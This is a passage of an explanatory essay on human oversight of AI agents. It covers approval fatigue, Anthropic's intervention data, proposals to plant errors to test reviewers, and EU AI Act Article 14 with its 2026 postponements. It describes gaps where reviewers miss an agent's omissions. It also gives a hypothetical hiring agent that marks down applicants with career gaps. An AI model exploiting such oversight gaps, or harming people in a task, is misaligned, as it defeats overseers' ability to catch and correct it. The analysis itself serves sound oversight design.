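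Anthropic believes that experienced users supervise more selectively. Both views hold that approving every action works badly, but they differ over whether anything adequate replaces it. The usage data can't show which view is right, because a user who has learned where agents go wrong and a user who has stopped caring would both switch on automatic approval. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could mean that the agent needed less correction, that people looked less closely, or both.

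Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. The difference is real but matters less when actions are reversible and mistakes are noticed. A programmer whose agent breaks the shop will read its next changes more carefully. But if an agent omits a relevant court case from a legal summary, the user may learn nothing because nobody notices the omission.

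Under one of their proposals, an employer could plant known errors in agents' work and count how many of them people catch, much as the patrol site could stage bad detours. If users with 750 sessions caught more than beginners did on comparable work, that would strongly support Anthropic's interpretation. So far, there is good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but no evidence that they catch more errors.

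Some remedies make sense on either view. The agent can finish a unit of work and present all the changes together for the user to judge before they take effect. Many programmers already review their colleagues' code this way. The user can also do some of the work without an agent, and leave the final approval to someone who doesn't gain from finishing early. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time per approval, but warn that employers could use these records for workplace surveillance.

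Anthropic recommends that governments not require approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in this, but approval fatigue is a good reason to agree. It proposes judging oversight by whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene". That is harder to check than whether someone approved each action, and a regulator would need some measure of it, such as the share of planted errors that people catch in time.

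### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main European rule on human oversight leaves most of this choice open. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
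- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A person on the loop can satisfy the rule. The rule requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

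The list covers the right abilities but sets no minimum for any of them. It does not specify the most systems one person may oversee, how quickly a stop must work or what share of errors the person must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since someone can know about the bias and still trust the system too readily. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but they are late. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives that delay as one reason for amending the Act.

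The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. They postponed three sections of the Act, including the one that contains Article 14, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
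| Systems built into products under listed EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Many of the machines that people supervise fall outside both rows. The Act excludes military systems. Cars, civil aircraft and ships' equipment are on a separate list, and the EU has to write oversight requirements for them into each sector's own law. The amendments moved machinery to that list too (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), and the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system no longer counts as a safety component if the purpose its provider declares is only to assist the user or improve performance.

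Whether a software agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that repairs a web shop's tax code normally isn't, but one that ranks job applicants is. From December 2027, the ranking agent's provider will have to say what a safe halt means for it. Suppose a recruiter notices that the agent has been marking down everyone with a career gap, and she stops it after it has processed 400 of 900 applications. If the agent has already emailed the rejections, she has stopped it too late for many of those 400 people. If it holds every decision until the batch is finished and a person has released it, she can discard the ranking and start again.
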